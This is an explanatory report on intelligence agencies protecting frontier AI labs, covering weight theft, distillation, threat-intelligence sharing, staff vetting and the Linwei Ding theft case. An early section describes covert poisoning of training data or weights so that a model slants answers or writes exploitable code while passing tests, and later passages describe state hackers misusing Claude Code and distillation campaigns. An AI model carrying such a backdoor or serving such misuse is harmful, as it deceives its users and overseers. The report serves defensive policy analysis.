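# Intelligence agencies as protectors of frontier AI labs: what they offer and what it costs

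## What frontier labs need protected, and which agencies offer to protect it

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to break into these companies, and the American and British governments now offer them help from intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, including warnings about particular attackers, background checks on staff, simulated attacks to find weak points, and tests of models before release. Companies can mostly choose whether to accept this help, but the choice is awkward because several of the agencies with the most to offer also break into computers and read other people's messages.

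### What an attacker would want

The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model and can try to strip out the safeguards its makers added. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but the finished weights can fit on a disk. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. By 2023, a study at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*.

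A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a distillation attack, someone collects a very large number of a model's answers and trains another model on them, against the owner's rules. The attacker uses the same service as paying customers, so there may be no break-in to detect, only an unusual pattern of questions. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

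A lab's training methods, which include how it chooses data, runs the training and fixes problems, may be worth more in the long run than any one model. A thief can use them to build later models too, whereas a model built from stolen weights will soon be overtaken by newer ones. Training methods are also hard to protect because the people who use them carry them in their heads.

Unreleased findings have become a target of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported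 that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work in this area and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Secrets of this sort used to sit mostly inside code-breaking agencies, which have much more of the physical security and legal protection needed to keep them than a software company does.

Labs also need to protect their customers' data. People paste contracts, source code, medical questions and draft policies into the labs' models, and a foreign intelligence service could target a lab just to search these records for secrets about its customers or material to pressure them with.

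Covert tampering with the model would be the hardest attack to notice. Someone who can slip material into the training data or alter the weights might make the model slant its answers on one subject, or write software with a flaw the attacker can exploit, while it still passes ordinary tests. Unlike a theft, this would leave the lab selling a compromised product without knowing it.

Criminals would take some of these things too, but a state is a harder opponent. A gang wants money, so it takes what it can sell or hold to ransom, and it moves on when a target costs more than it pays. A state can spend more on a theft than the goods would sell for, and it can wait for years. It can collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, or tamper with equipment on its way to the buyer. It can also recruit an employee, pressure the employee's relatives back home, or order companies on its own soil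 to cooperate. State hackers often begin with the same stolen passwords as other hackers, so ordinary security still helps. But a lab that keeps criminals out may still have been breached by a foreign intelligence service, and may never find out.

### Secrets, and who may see them

Much of what governments know about foreign spies is classified, meaning that only people the government has approved may legally see it. An official cannot simply forward a classified warning to a company's security team. The United States grades classified information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much its disclosure could harm national security.

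A security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information. It normally follows a long background investigation, and a cleared person may still see only what their work requires. Vetting is any background check for trustworthiness, whether or not it leads to a clearance.

### The agencies

The NSA is a signals intelligence agency, which means it intercepts communications and breaks codes. It also defends the government's own sensitive networks. This duty to protect its country's systems while breaking into those of others is called its dual mission. The NSA (2026) openly describes its field as cryptology, which includes both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. General Joshua Rudd, answering questions from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before he became director, discussed four posts that one person holds together: director of the NSA,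 chief of the Central Security Service (which ties in the armed forces' own code-breakers), commander of US Cyber Command (which fights through computer networks) and National Manager for the security of military and intelligence systems. The official responsible for protecting a lab is therefore also responsible for espionage and cyberattack.

Within the NSA, labs deal mainly with the AI Security Center. Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it in 2023 to consolidate the NSA's scattered work on AI security, and promised close work with industry, universities and selected foreign partners, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center because President Trump wants officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand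 AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. The NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the work as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers the threats of poisoned training, misuse and theft described above fairly well. The centre is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office through which the NSA works with private companies.

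The FBI is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service. It is responsible for investigating foreign spying inside the United States, so if a lab caught an engineer sending model weights abroad, FBI agents would investigate. It also runs its own informants and wiretaps, mostly domestically.

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), Jay Clayton, oversees and coordinates the intelligence agencies but runs no large eavesdropping operation of his own. In October 2026 Trump also put him in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force", a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

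The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and advises the companies that run power grids, water supplies and telephone systems. It does not spy, so in principle it is the natural partner for a lab that is nervous about the NSA, but it seems to have lost influence. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in Clayton's task force. Two weeks later, however, CISA joined the NSA and others in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that cause damage their users did not intend, especially during testing.

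CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a civilian body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. NIST's current official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a different name and makes it the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Although CAISI is civilian, the same description commits it to developing and running tests with the intelligence community. NSA staff also sit on its national security taskforce, which by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In June 2026 Senator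 Budd's office asked the White House, in *CAISI Letter* (2026), about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

Britain divides the work along similar lines. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, has the same dual mission as the NSA. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has its own name and reputation but is part of GCHQ, is the agency's public face for defence. It advises companies and helps them through serious attacks. MI5, the domestic security service, uses agents and surveillance, among other means, to catch spies and terrorists. Its protective security arm, the National Protective Security Authority, advises on the less digital side of security, such as disloyal staff, visitors, locks and buildings. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian body in the science ministry, tests AI models. As in the United States, the civilian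 body has ties to the intelligence agencies. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access through AISI to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking ability, though GCHQ was not named.

### What the June 2026 memorandum offers

The fullest public list of what American agencies may do for a lab is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation attacks. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the DNI and the director of the NSA, who is to work through the AI Security Center. The section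 does not mention CISA or CAISI. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, so the list is a menu and gives no lab a right to anything on it:

- Sharing threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, by what methods, and how to recognise the attack. It might be the address of a server that a hacking group uses, or word that the group has taken an interest in one particular company.
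- Joint AI red-team exercises. Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system or model to find its weaknesses. The wording leaves open whether the target is the lab's network or the model. It does say "joint", so agency staff would see the weaknesses at the same time as the lab does.
- Help with personnel vetting. An employer can check a degree and call a referee. A government can also search its own files for contacts with foreign intelligence services. The section does not settle whether "assisting" means advice, a search of those files or a full clearance.
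- Joint security research that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". The memorandum gives no examples. Work that depends on classified knowledge of how foreign services attack hardware would seem to fit.
- Better physical and digital security for data centres, the warehouses of computers on which models train and run. Labs rent much of this capacity, so the agencies would often have to deal with the landlord as well as the lab.
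- Technical support like that for the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that make weapons and equipment for the armed forces. The NSA already gives those contractors free cybersecurity services. Here a lab could receive something similar without selling the government a single missile.

The agencies must coordinate their approaches to companies "when practicable", which suggests that someone foresaw several of them contacting the same lab at around the same time.

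The agencies have a motive for offering protection, and the memorandum states it openly. Section 2(a) orders them to build "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" so that their own people get the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Section 4(a) tells them to rewrite their purchasing rules, within the same 120 days, so that they can quickly take on new models from several suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, connects the two provisions in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. On his reading, a government that cannot build frontier models itself has to create leverage over the firms that can, using contracts, security partnerships and the implicit threat of ending contracts. If so, free protection is also part of how a large customer courts its suppliers.

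The NSA is also keen to use the labs' models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing. Defense One, citing The New York Times, added that the NSA was already trying out Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency's dual mission thus extends to the labs' own products. The AI Security Center, its protective unit, is also to supply most of the expertise for a task force that puts commercial models onto the military's and the NSA's most secret networks, The Decoder reported. Under Executive Order 14409,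 from the same week as the memorandum, the NSA's director also decides which models qualify for voluntary government testing before release.

An agency that depends on a lab's model as a customer has good reason to protect it from thieves and saboteurs, so its self-interest is a fair basis for trust. But the lab has no way to find out whether what the agency learns while guarding the model, such as its hidden abilities, also goes to the people who break into foreign networks.

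### Why a lab might accept anyway

The case for agency help rests on knowledge that no company can legally sell. A lab sees only what happens on its own network, and a private security firm sees what happens on its clients' networks. An agency that reads a foreign service's messages may learn which lab that service has chosen to target, and which employee or supplier it hopes to use, before the lab sees any sign of an attack. A private firm that gathered this information the same way would be committing a crime. Agencies also have relevant skills, and VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the top models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. That claim is convincing on encryption but probably too strong on testing models, since CAISI already does some of that work.

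This protection has three drawbacks. The agencies also spy and attack, so they can have reasons to leave open a weakness that a lab, and everyone who relies on it, would want closed. Their work is classified, so other scientists may be unable to read research that passes through the agencies, including research on making AI safe. And because so much of what the agencies do is secret, a lab, a legislator or an ordinary user can seldom check whether the protection works, or what else the agencies did while providing it.

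## Threat intelligence: turning a secret into a warning a company can use

Of the six kinds of help in the June memorandum, threat intelligence is the one for which a lab most clearly needs an agency. But the agency's knowledge starts out secret, and a lab's security team needs something it can enter into a filter. Turning the secret into a usable warning takes several steps, most of which add delay or remove detail.

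### From an intercept to a blocked web page

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message between two hackers who work for a foreign intelligence service. They have built a fake login page to collect the passwords of engineers at a frontier lab, and they plan to email the link on Monday. An analyst has to find this message among many others, translate it, and work out which company the hackers mean, since they may well use a nickname. If that takes until Tuesday, the hackers may already have the passwords.

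The agency then has to weigh the risk to its source. If the lab blocks the page an hour after it goes up, the hackers may wonder how the lab knew and move to a channel that the NSA cannot read. The agency would lose whatever else it might have learned there, including warnings for other companies, to protect a single lab. Officials can reduce that risk by waiting until the web address appears somewhere public, which delays the warning, or by including it in a long list of other addresses, which gives the lab no sign that it matters.

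Next, someone has to write a version that can be shared outside the agency. The shareable facts are called indicators. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2012), on their use in an early sharing programme, sorts them into internet addresses, domain names, email headers, files, and "strings", which are distinctive sequences that identify malicious activity. Here the indicators would be the fake page's domain name and perhaps the subject line of the email. The writer would probably cut the hackers' employer and their plans for Monday, although a security team would want to know both.

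Even the domain name may stay secret. In the DHS programme, an indicator's classification depended on its source, and the department's cyber analysts had no power to classify information themselves. A later audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found a similar practice, in which analysts who copy part of an indicator into a new one give the copy the original's marking. A web address that anyone could type into a browser can therefore be secret because of where an analyst read it. Where it could, DHS preferred to avoid this problem by finding the same address in an unclassified source. DHS also tested indicators for false alarms before release. Testing is sensible because a bad indicator can cut a company off from a legitimate site, but it takes more time.

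If the warning remains classified, the agency needs someone at the lab with a clearance to receive it. DHS OIG counted 1,991 active clearances that the department maintained for people in the private sector in 2024, across every industry it works with. When nobody suitable at a company has one, intelligence agencies work through DHS and other departments to reach it, a "game of telephone" that can end after the attack has succeeded, according to The Cipher Brief's *Measuring the Web of Cyber Information Sharing*. Even a cleared security chief may be unable to tell an engineer, or the colleague who has to change the engineer's password, why it needs changing tonight.

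The lab can then block the page, search its records for anyone who has already visited, and reset their passwords. It needs only the domain name to do this. But hackers can register a new domain in minutes, so a domain name is soon out of date. Knowledge of how a group works, or whom it has chosen as a target, stays useful for longer, but it is harder to declassify because fewer sources could have supplied it.

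### What the defence contractors got

In 2011 the Pentagon tried to get around the shortage of cleared staff by giving classified indicators to internet carriers instead of to the companies being protected. The carriers used the indicators to filter defence contractors' traffic. According to DHS, they quarantined infected incoming emails and blocked lookups of malicious domains, a technique called DNS sinkholing. (DNS turns a domain name into a numerical address, so whoever answers the lookup can send the computer somewhere harmless.) The 17 original participants included Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, according to ExecutiveGov.

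About halfway through the planned 90 days, William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, said the pilot had already revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. A signature is an indicator in a form that a machine can match against traffic.

Carnegie Mellon University, which evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon, was less impressed. The NSA's signatures were at first "stale when deployed", and many offered no protection beyond what the companies could provide themselves, according to Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. Only two of the 52 cases of malicious activity were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have. This figure comes from ExecutiveGov's summary of a Washington Post report on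 the study, which the Pentagon gave to Congress but did not release to the public.

The two accounts may be compatible. Lynn could have counted every blocked email and the researchers every separate incident, and a signature can be new to the Pentagon without being new to Lockheed Martin. The figure of two in 52 also comes from a small sample and doesn't measure how much harm the two attacks would have done. Still, some participants seem to have reached a view similar to the researchers'. Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012) reported that five of the 17 companies withdrew during the pilot and one of the carriers left at the end. Defense Daily reported that the head of US Cyber Command admitted to initial shortcomings but argued that the military had since applied the lessons.

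The evaluation found that companies with weaker defences stood to gain most. Google, which runs one of the world's largest security operations, would probably learn little from a list of bad domains, while a lab that has grown quickly might learn more. The pilot did not test the warning that would be most useful to either, in which an official tells the company that a particular foreign service is targeting a particular employee or system. The poor score is good evidence against bulk lists of signatures but weak evidence about such specific warnings.

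The carriers proved that they could be trusted with NSA data, so the government did not need to monitor private networks directly. The cloud companies that rent computers to AI labs could do the same job, but someone would have to pay for it. When DHS offered a version of the scheme called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, about 54 companies expressed interest, but with no government money available, few made the investment needed to receive the data, according to Federal News Network's *DHS finds classified cyber sharing program slow to take off*.

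### Sharing by machine

DHS also tried sharing unclassified indicators automatically, which requires no clearances. Its Automated Indicator Sharing service began in 2016. Participants connect for free, receive machine-readable indicators, and can submit their own. Two years later, about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving the data but only six were contributing any, according to Defense One's *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Are Sharing Cyber Threat Data with DHS* (2018). This is unsurprising, since reading the feed takes a company little effort, while contributing takes staff time and may reveal that the company has been attacked.

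DHS OIG's figures show how the service has done since its peak.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the 2022 collapse happened because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a single cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants. The ten million indicators are also weak evidence of attacks prevented, since nobody knows how many were new to the companies that received them. The auditors surveyed 135 participants about the service, and ten replied. Those ten found it useful, but companies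 that had lost interest were presumably less likely to reply. The service cost about $1 million a month to run.

The electricity industry has a more demanding arrangement, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program. Participating utilities place a device at the edge of their networks that copies data about their traffic and sends it, encrypted, to a Department of Energy laboratory. Cleared analysts there compare it with classified intelligence, and the industry's information-sharing centre passes warnings back. Because the company's data goes to the analysts, instead of the intelligence going to the company as usual, they can tell a utility that it has a problem without first releasing everything they know. Participating utilities serve roughly three quarters of American electricity customers, which is impressive coverage but doesn't show how many attacks the program has stopped.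 A frontier lab that copied the design would give the government a continuous view of its network traffic, which is much more than it gives up by subscribing to a list.

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center asks for less. Its services for defence contractors include protective DNS, which uses the same basic idea as sinkholing. A commercial provider handles a company's lookups and refuses those that lead to known malicious sites. MeriTalk's *NSA Pilot Providing Secure DNS Services to DIB* quoted Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's head of cybersecurity, citing an agency estimate that secure DNS could hamper 92 percent of malware attacks. The agency made that estimate to justify the service, and the pilot's results may have been different. The NSA puts the defence industrial base at more than 100,000 companies, so an automated filter is about the only help it could give most of them. There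 are far fewer frontier labs, so the centre could in principle give each one an analyst who knows its systems.

### The law that makes companies willing to share

A company that tells the government or a competitor about an attack takes a legal risk. Customers might sue over the data it passed on, a regulator might use its admission against it, and sharing information with competitors can violate antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 keeps sharing voluntary and reduces these risks. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the federal government or one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies also keep legal privilege over what they share, and the information is exempt from public records requests, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information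 Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. The Act also limits what regulators may do with the information.

According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Congress let the act lapse when its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, revived it until January 2026, and then extended it to the end of September in a law signed on 3 February. That law applied retroactively from the original expiry. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, wrote that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary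 Peters, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

It is unclear how much harm the uncertainty has done. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though he thought new organisations might be holding back. Daniel is probably better placed to judge because his organisation exists to share intelligence, but its members had already committed to sharing. Extending the act would not fix another problem he reported, which is that CISA (the agency) was sending fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff.

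For labs, it is also unclear whether the act covers distillation attacks, because Congress wrote it with break-ins in mind and a distillation attack need not involve one. Daniel thinks one could argue that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks by name. The antitrust protection matters here too, because labs that swap lists of suspected distillers are competitors agreeing, in effect, on whom to refuse as customers.

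### What labs already see for themselves

Labs have detected much misuse by watching their own services. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few. The company noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, warned targeted organisations and contacted the authorities. OpenAI, which has published reports on misuse since February 2024, said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including those behind scams and propaganda as well as state hacking.

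In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, saying they had extracted Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic identified the three companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. In the same month Google reported a distillation attempt that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning.

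These reports are accusations by companies with a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can check only part of them. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report contained no indicators, so other defenders had nothing to load into their filters. Even so, the labs found these campaigns on their own systems, where they have the account records and the questions users asked, and can close the accounts. An agency probably would not have found most of the campaigns sooner.

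An agency could tell a lab who was behind the accounts. A lab can show that requests came from servers linked to a particular company, but it would struggle to show that a government ordered the work. The White House memorandum directs the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and an agency doing that might learn of a distillation campaign from the people planning it. Plans to steal weights or recruit staff may never involve the lab's product, so agency warnings would probably help labs more against those than against distillation, even though distillation is the only kind of attack the partnership section names.

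### What goes back to the agency

Labs have information that agencies want. When a foreign hacker uses a lab's model to write an attack, the lab can read the hacker's instructions and see which targets are mentioned and where the work goes wrong. An intelligence service would normally have to break into the hacker's computer to get this much detail.

The defence contractor programme limited what information went back to the government. If a signature matched, the carrier told the contractor and, with the contractor's permission, could also tell DHS that a match had occurred. DHS called this "fact of occurrence" information and said it would contain no personal details, though DHS could pass it to the Pentagon. The indicators could include email addresses and subject lines, and analysts were supposed to delete any personal information irrelevant to the threat.

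It would be difficult to keep a lab's reports that narrow. The evidence of misuse is often the conversation itself, which can contain names, source code or documents stolen from a third party. Government guidelines under the 2015 act call for removing personal information that does not relate directly to the threat, but when the threat is what someone typed, much of the text relates to it. Labs will also sometimes report innocent users. A graduate student who runs a hundred thousand questions through a model for a thesis can look like a distiller, and would have no obvious way to find out that a lab had passed the account to an intelligence agency. The exemption from public records requests, which makes companies more willing to share, also makes such mistakes harder to uncover.

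The NSA both gathers foreign intelligence and helps defend U.S. networks, which complicates the exchange further. A lab that finds a foreign spy among its users will usually want to close the account, but the NSA might prefer to leave it open and watch. There is no public evidence that the NSA has asked a lab to do this, but a lab should settle in advance who decides whether to close such an account.

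The memorandum gives little guidance on any of this. It requires the use of AI in national security to respect privacy law, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticizes it for telling agencies little about how to do so. Its 120-day deadline for setting up partnerships passed on 3 October 2026, and neither the agencies nor the labs appear to have published a sharing agreement made under it. The memorandum's annex may contain terms, but it is classified, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

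A public provision of the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the permitted reasons. If a lab receives warnings under a government contract and then falls out with the government over how the military uses its model, those warnings could depend on a waiver that has to be renewed every year.

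## Vetting the people who can reach a model

Warnings about fake login pages don't protect a lab from an engineer who already has a legitimate login. The June memorandum also lets agencies help vet a lab's staff. The most thorough vetting the American government offers is the security clearance, but it is designed to protect government secrets and is not well suited to protecting a company's.

### How an American clearance works

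A person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them for a job that requires classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). A contractor's employee goes through the same process after the company asks the agency it works for to sponsor them. This is a problem for labs because model weights are normally company property and not classified, so an engineer who handles them but never reads a classified document has no obvious claim to a clearance. Clearances fit better where the work involves government secrets, such as the cryptography work at labs that the NSA has proposed clearances for.

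The applicant fills in a questionnaire, long known as the SF-86, which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests, mostly over the past seven to ten years. Investigators, most of whom work for the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then check the answers. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, and some agencies add a polygraph test.

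A government official then decides whether to trust the person, a step called adjudication. The official applies the thirteen guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover subjects including allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol and misuse of computers. Officials have to consider the "whole person", including how serious a problem was and how long ago it happened, so an old debt does not necessarily disqualify an applicant. Lying about the debt on the form counts separately against the applicant, and may count for more than the debt itself. Officials must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

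A person who is denied a clearance can appeal, usually to a board or an administrative judge inside the same agency. Courts generally will not review the decision.

Checks continue after approval. Under continuous vetting, computers search official records for signs of trouble, such as an arrest, and alert security staff. This has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. In April 2026, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' staff, who must instead submit a new questionnaire every five years. Some alerts still need an investigator, and the backlog of these rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

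The wait for a first clearance is long. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published DCSA's latest averages for applicants from industry.

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The Performance Accountability Council gives a lower figure, 60 days for top secret investigations, but leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Congress's auditors at GAO have found the government's data on waiting times too unreliable for proper oversight. About 80 percent of workers going through federal vetting can start before the final decision, on a preliminary one based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. If a lab needed its staff fully cleared, however, it could release a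 new model before a new engineer was allowed to work on that model.

### British vetting, and what a company can do alone

Britain also requires a sponsor, and its checks come in levels. The lightest, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, covers identity, employment history, the right to work and any unspent criminal convictions, but it is not a clearance. A Security Check, which is needed for regular access to secret material, adds a search of credit records and of MI5's files. Developed Vetting, for top secret work, adds a long interview with the applicant about their private life and finances, and interviews with people who know them.

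For a lab, the biggest difference between American and British vetting is how they treat foreigners. Generally only American citizens can hold an American clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access, but only for compelling reasons and only if it can properly investigate the previous ten years of that person's life, which it probably can't do for someone who lived in China until 2020. British rules put more weight on residence. A Security Check usually requires about five years in the country, and although some posts are reserved for British citizens, foreign nationality is not an automatic bar. An Indian researcher in London might therefore pass a Security Check, while an Indian colleague in San Francisco could not apply for an American clearance.

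Companies can do some vetting without either government. An American employer can check degrees and references, search court records and read an applicant's public posts. If it buys a background report, federal law requires it to get the applicant's written consent first and to show the applicant the report before acting on it. Another federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that companies including Google and OpenAI had tightened staff screening because of worries about Chinese spying.

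An employer also has one large advantage over any investigator, which is that it can watch what people do on its computers every day.

### What a government can look up

An agency can find information about a person that a former manager's reference would not contain. It can search for a name in intercepted messages, informants' reports, border records and files from allied services. It may know that the consultant who keeps inviting an engineer to conferences abroad works for a foreign intelligence service.

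The same material is hard to challenge. The guidelines allow officials to count counterintelligence information against an applicant even if it is classified. A person refused a clearance has a right to a written explanation, but only one as detailed as national security permits. An applicant whom an informant has confused with someone of the same name may therefore never learn of the mistake.

The employer may not learn much either. In March 2026, contractors' representatives on NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on industrial security, were still asking what had happened to a policy on sharing information about insider threats. A lab that relied on government vetting might get only a yes or a no, and be unable to tell whether someone was rejected as a suspected spy or for having a relative who works for a foreign government.

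Vetting files are themselves worth stealing. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and officials privately blamed China. Similar files on a lab's engineers would record their debts, illnesses and relatives abroad, which would help anyone trying to recruit or blackmail them.

### The Google engineer

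The case of Linwei Ding is an unusually well-documented example of how an insider can take secrets from a frontier lab. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the computers that train AI models, so he had permission to read much of what he later stole. From May 2022 he copied confidential material into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). A member of Google's security team testified that the copying removed the authors' names and folder labels that the company's monitoring software looked for, The Wire China reported. Ding eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages. The charges concerned the design of Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, not model weights.

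In June 2022 a Beijing start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. He spent nearly five months in China that winter, helped the company seek investors, and then founded his own firm. He told Google about neither company. In November 2023 he pitched his firm at an event in Beijing, offering on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Meanwhile, an intern in California was swiping Ding's badge so that he would seem to be in the office.

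Google nearly caught him that December, when its security staff noticed a separate batch of uploads. The investigator who called him noticed that his room was very dark. It was one in the morning where he was. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Google closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing event. Google then checked its old logs, found the earlier uploads and called the FBI. Agents searched his home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

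In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He let the theft convictions stand, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After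 IP Theft Trial*).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

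A check before hiring would probably have found nothing. In 2019 Ding had a master's degree from the University of Southern California and several years' experience at American chip companies. The recruiter in China who later found him the start-up job first contacted him in August 2020. A clearance requirement would have excluded him because he was not a citizen, but it would also have excluded every other foreigner on his team. It would not have excluded Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, who took more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area. The files included technology for detecting missile launches, and Gong received a 46-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

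Regular checks during Ding's employment would have had a better chance of catching him. Cleared staff must report foreign travel and outside jobs. Ding would presumably have lied, but border records would have shown his months in China, and that might have led someone to ask about his employer there. An ordinary search for arrests and unpaid debts might well have found nothing. Google already had much of the evidence, including laptop logs showing he was in China while someone was using his badge to open doors in California. But its software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and until the tip nobody had reason to look at his old ones.

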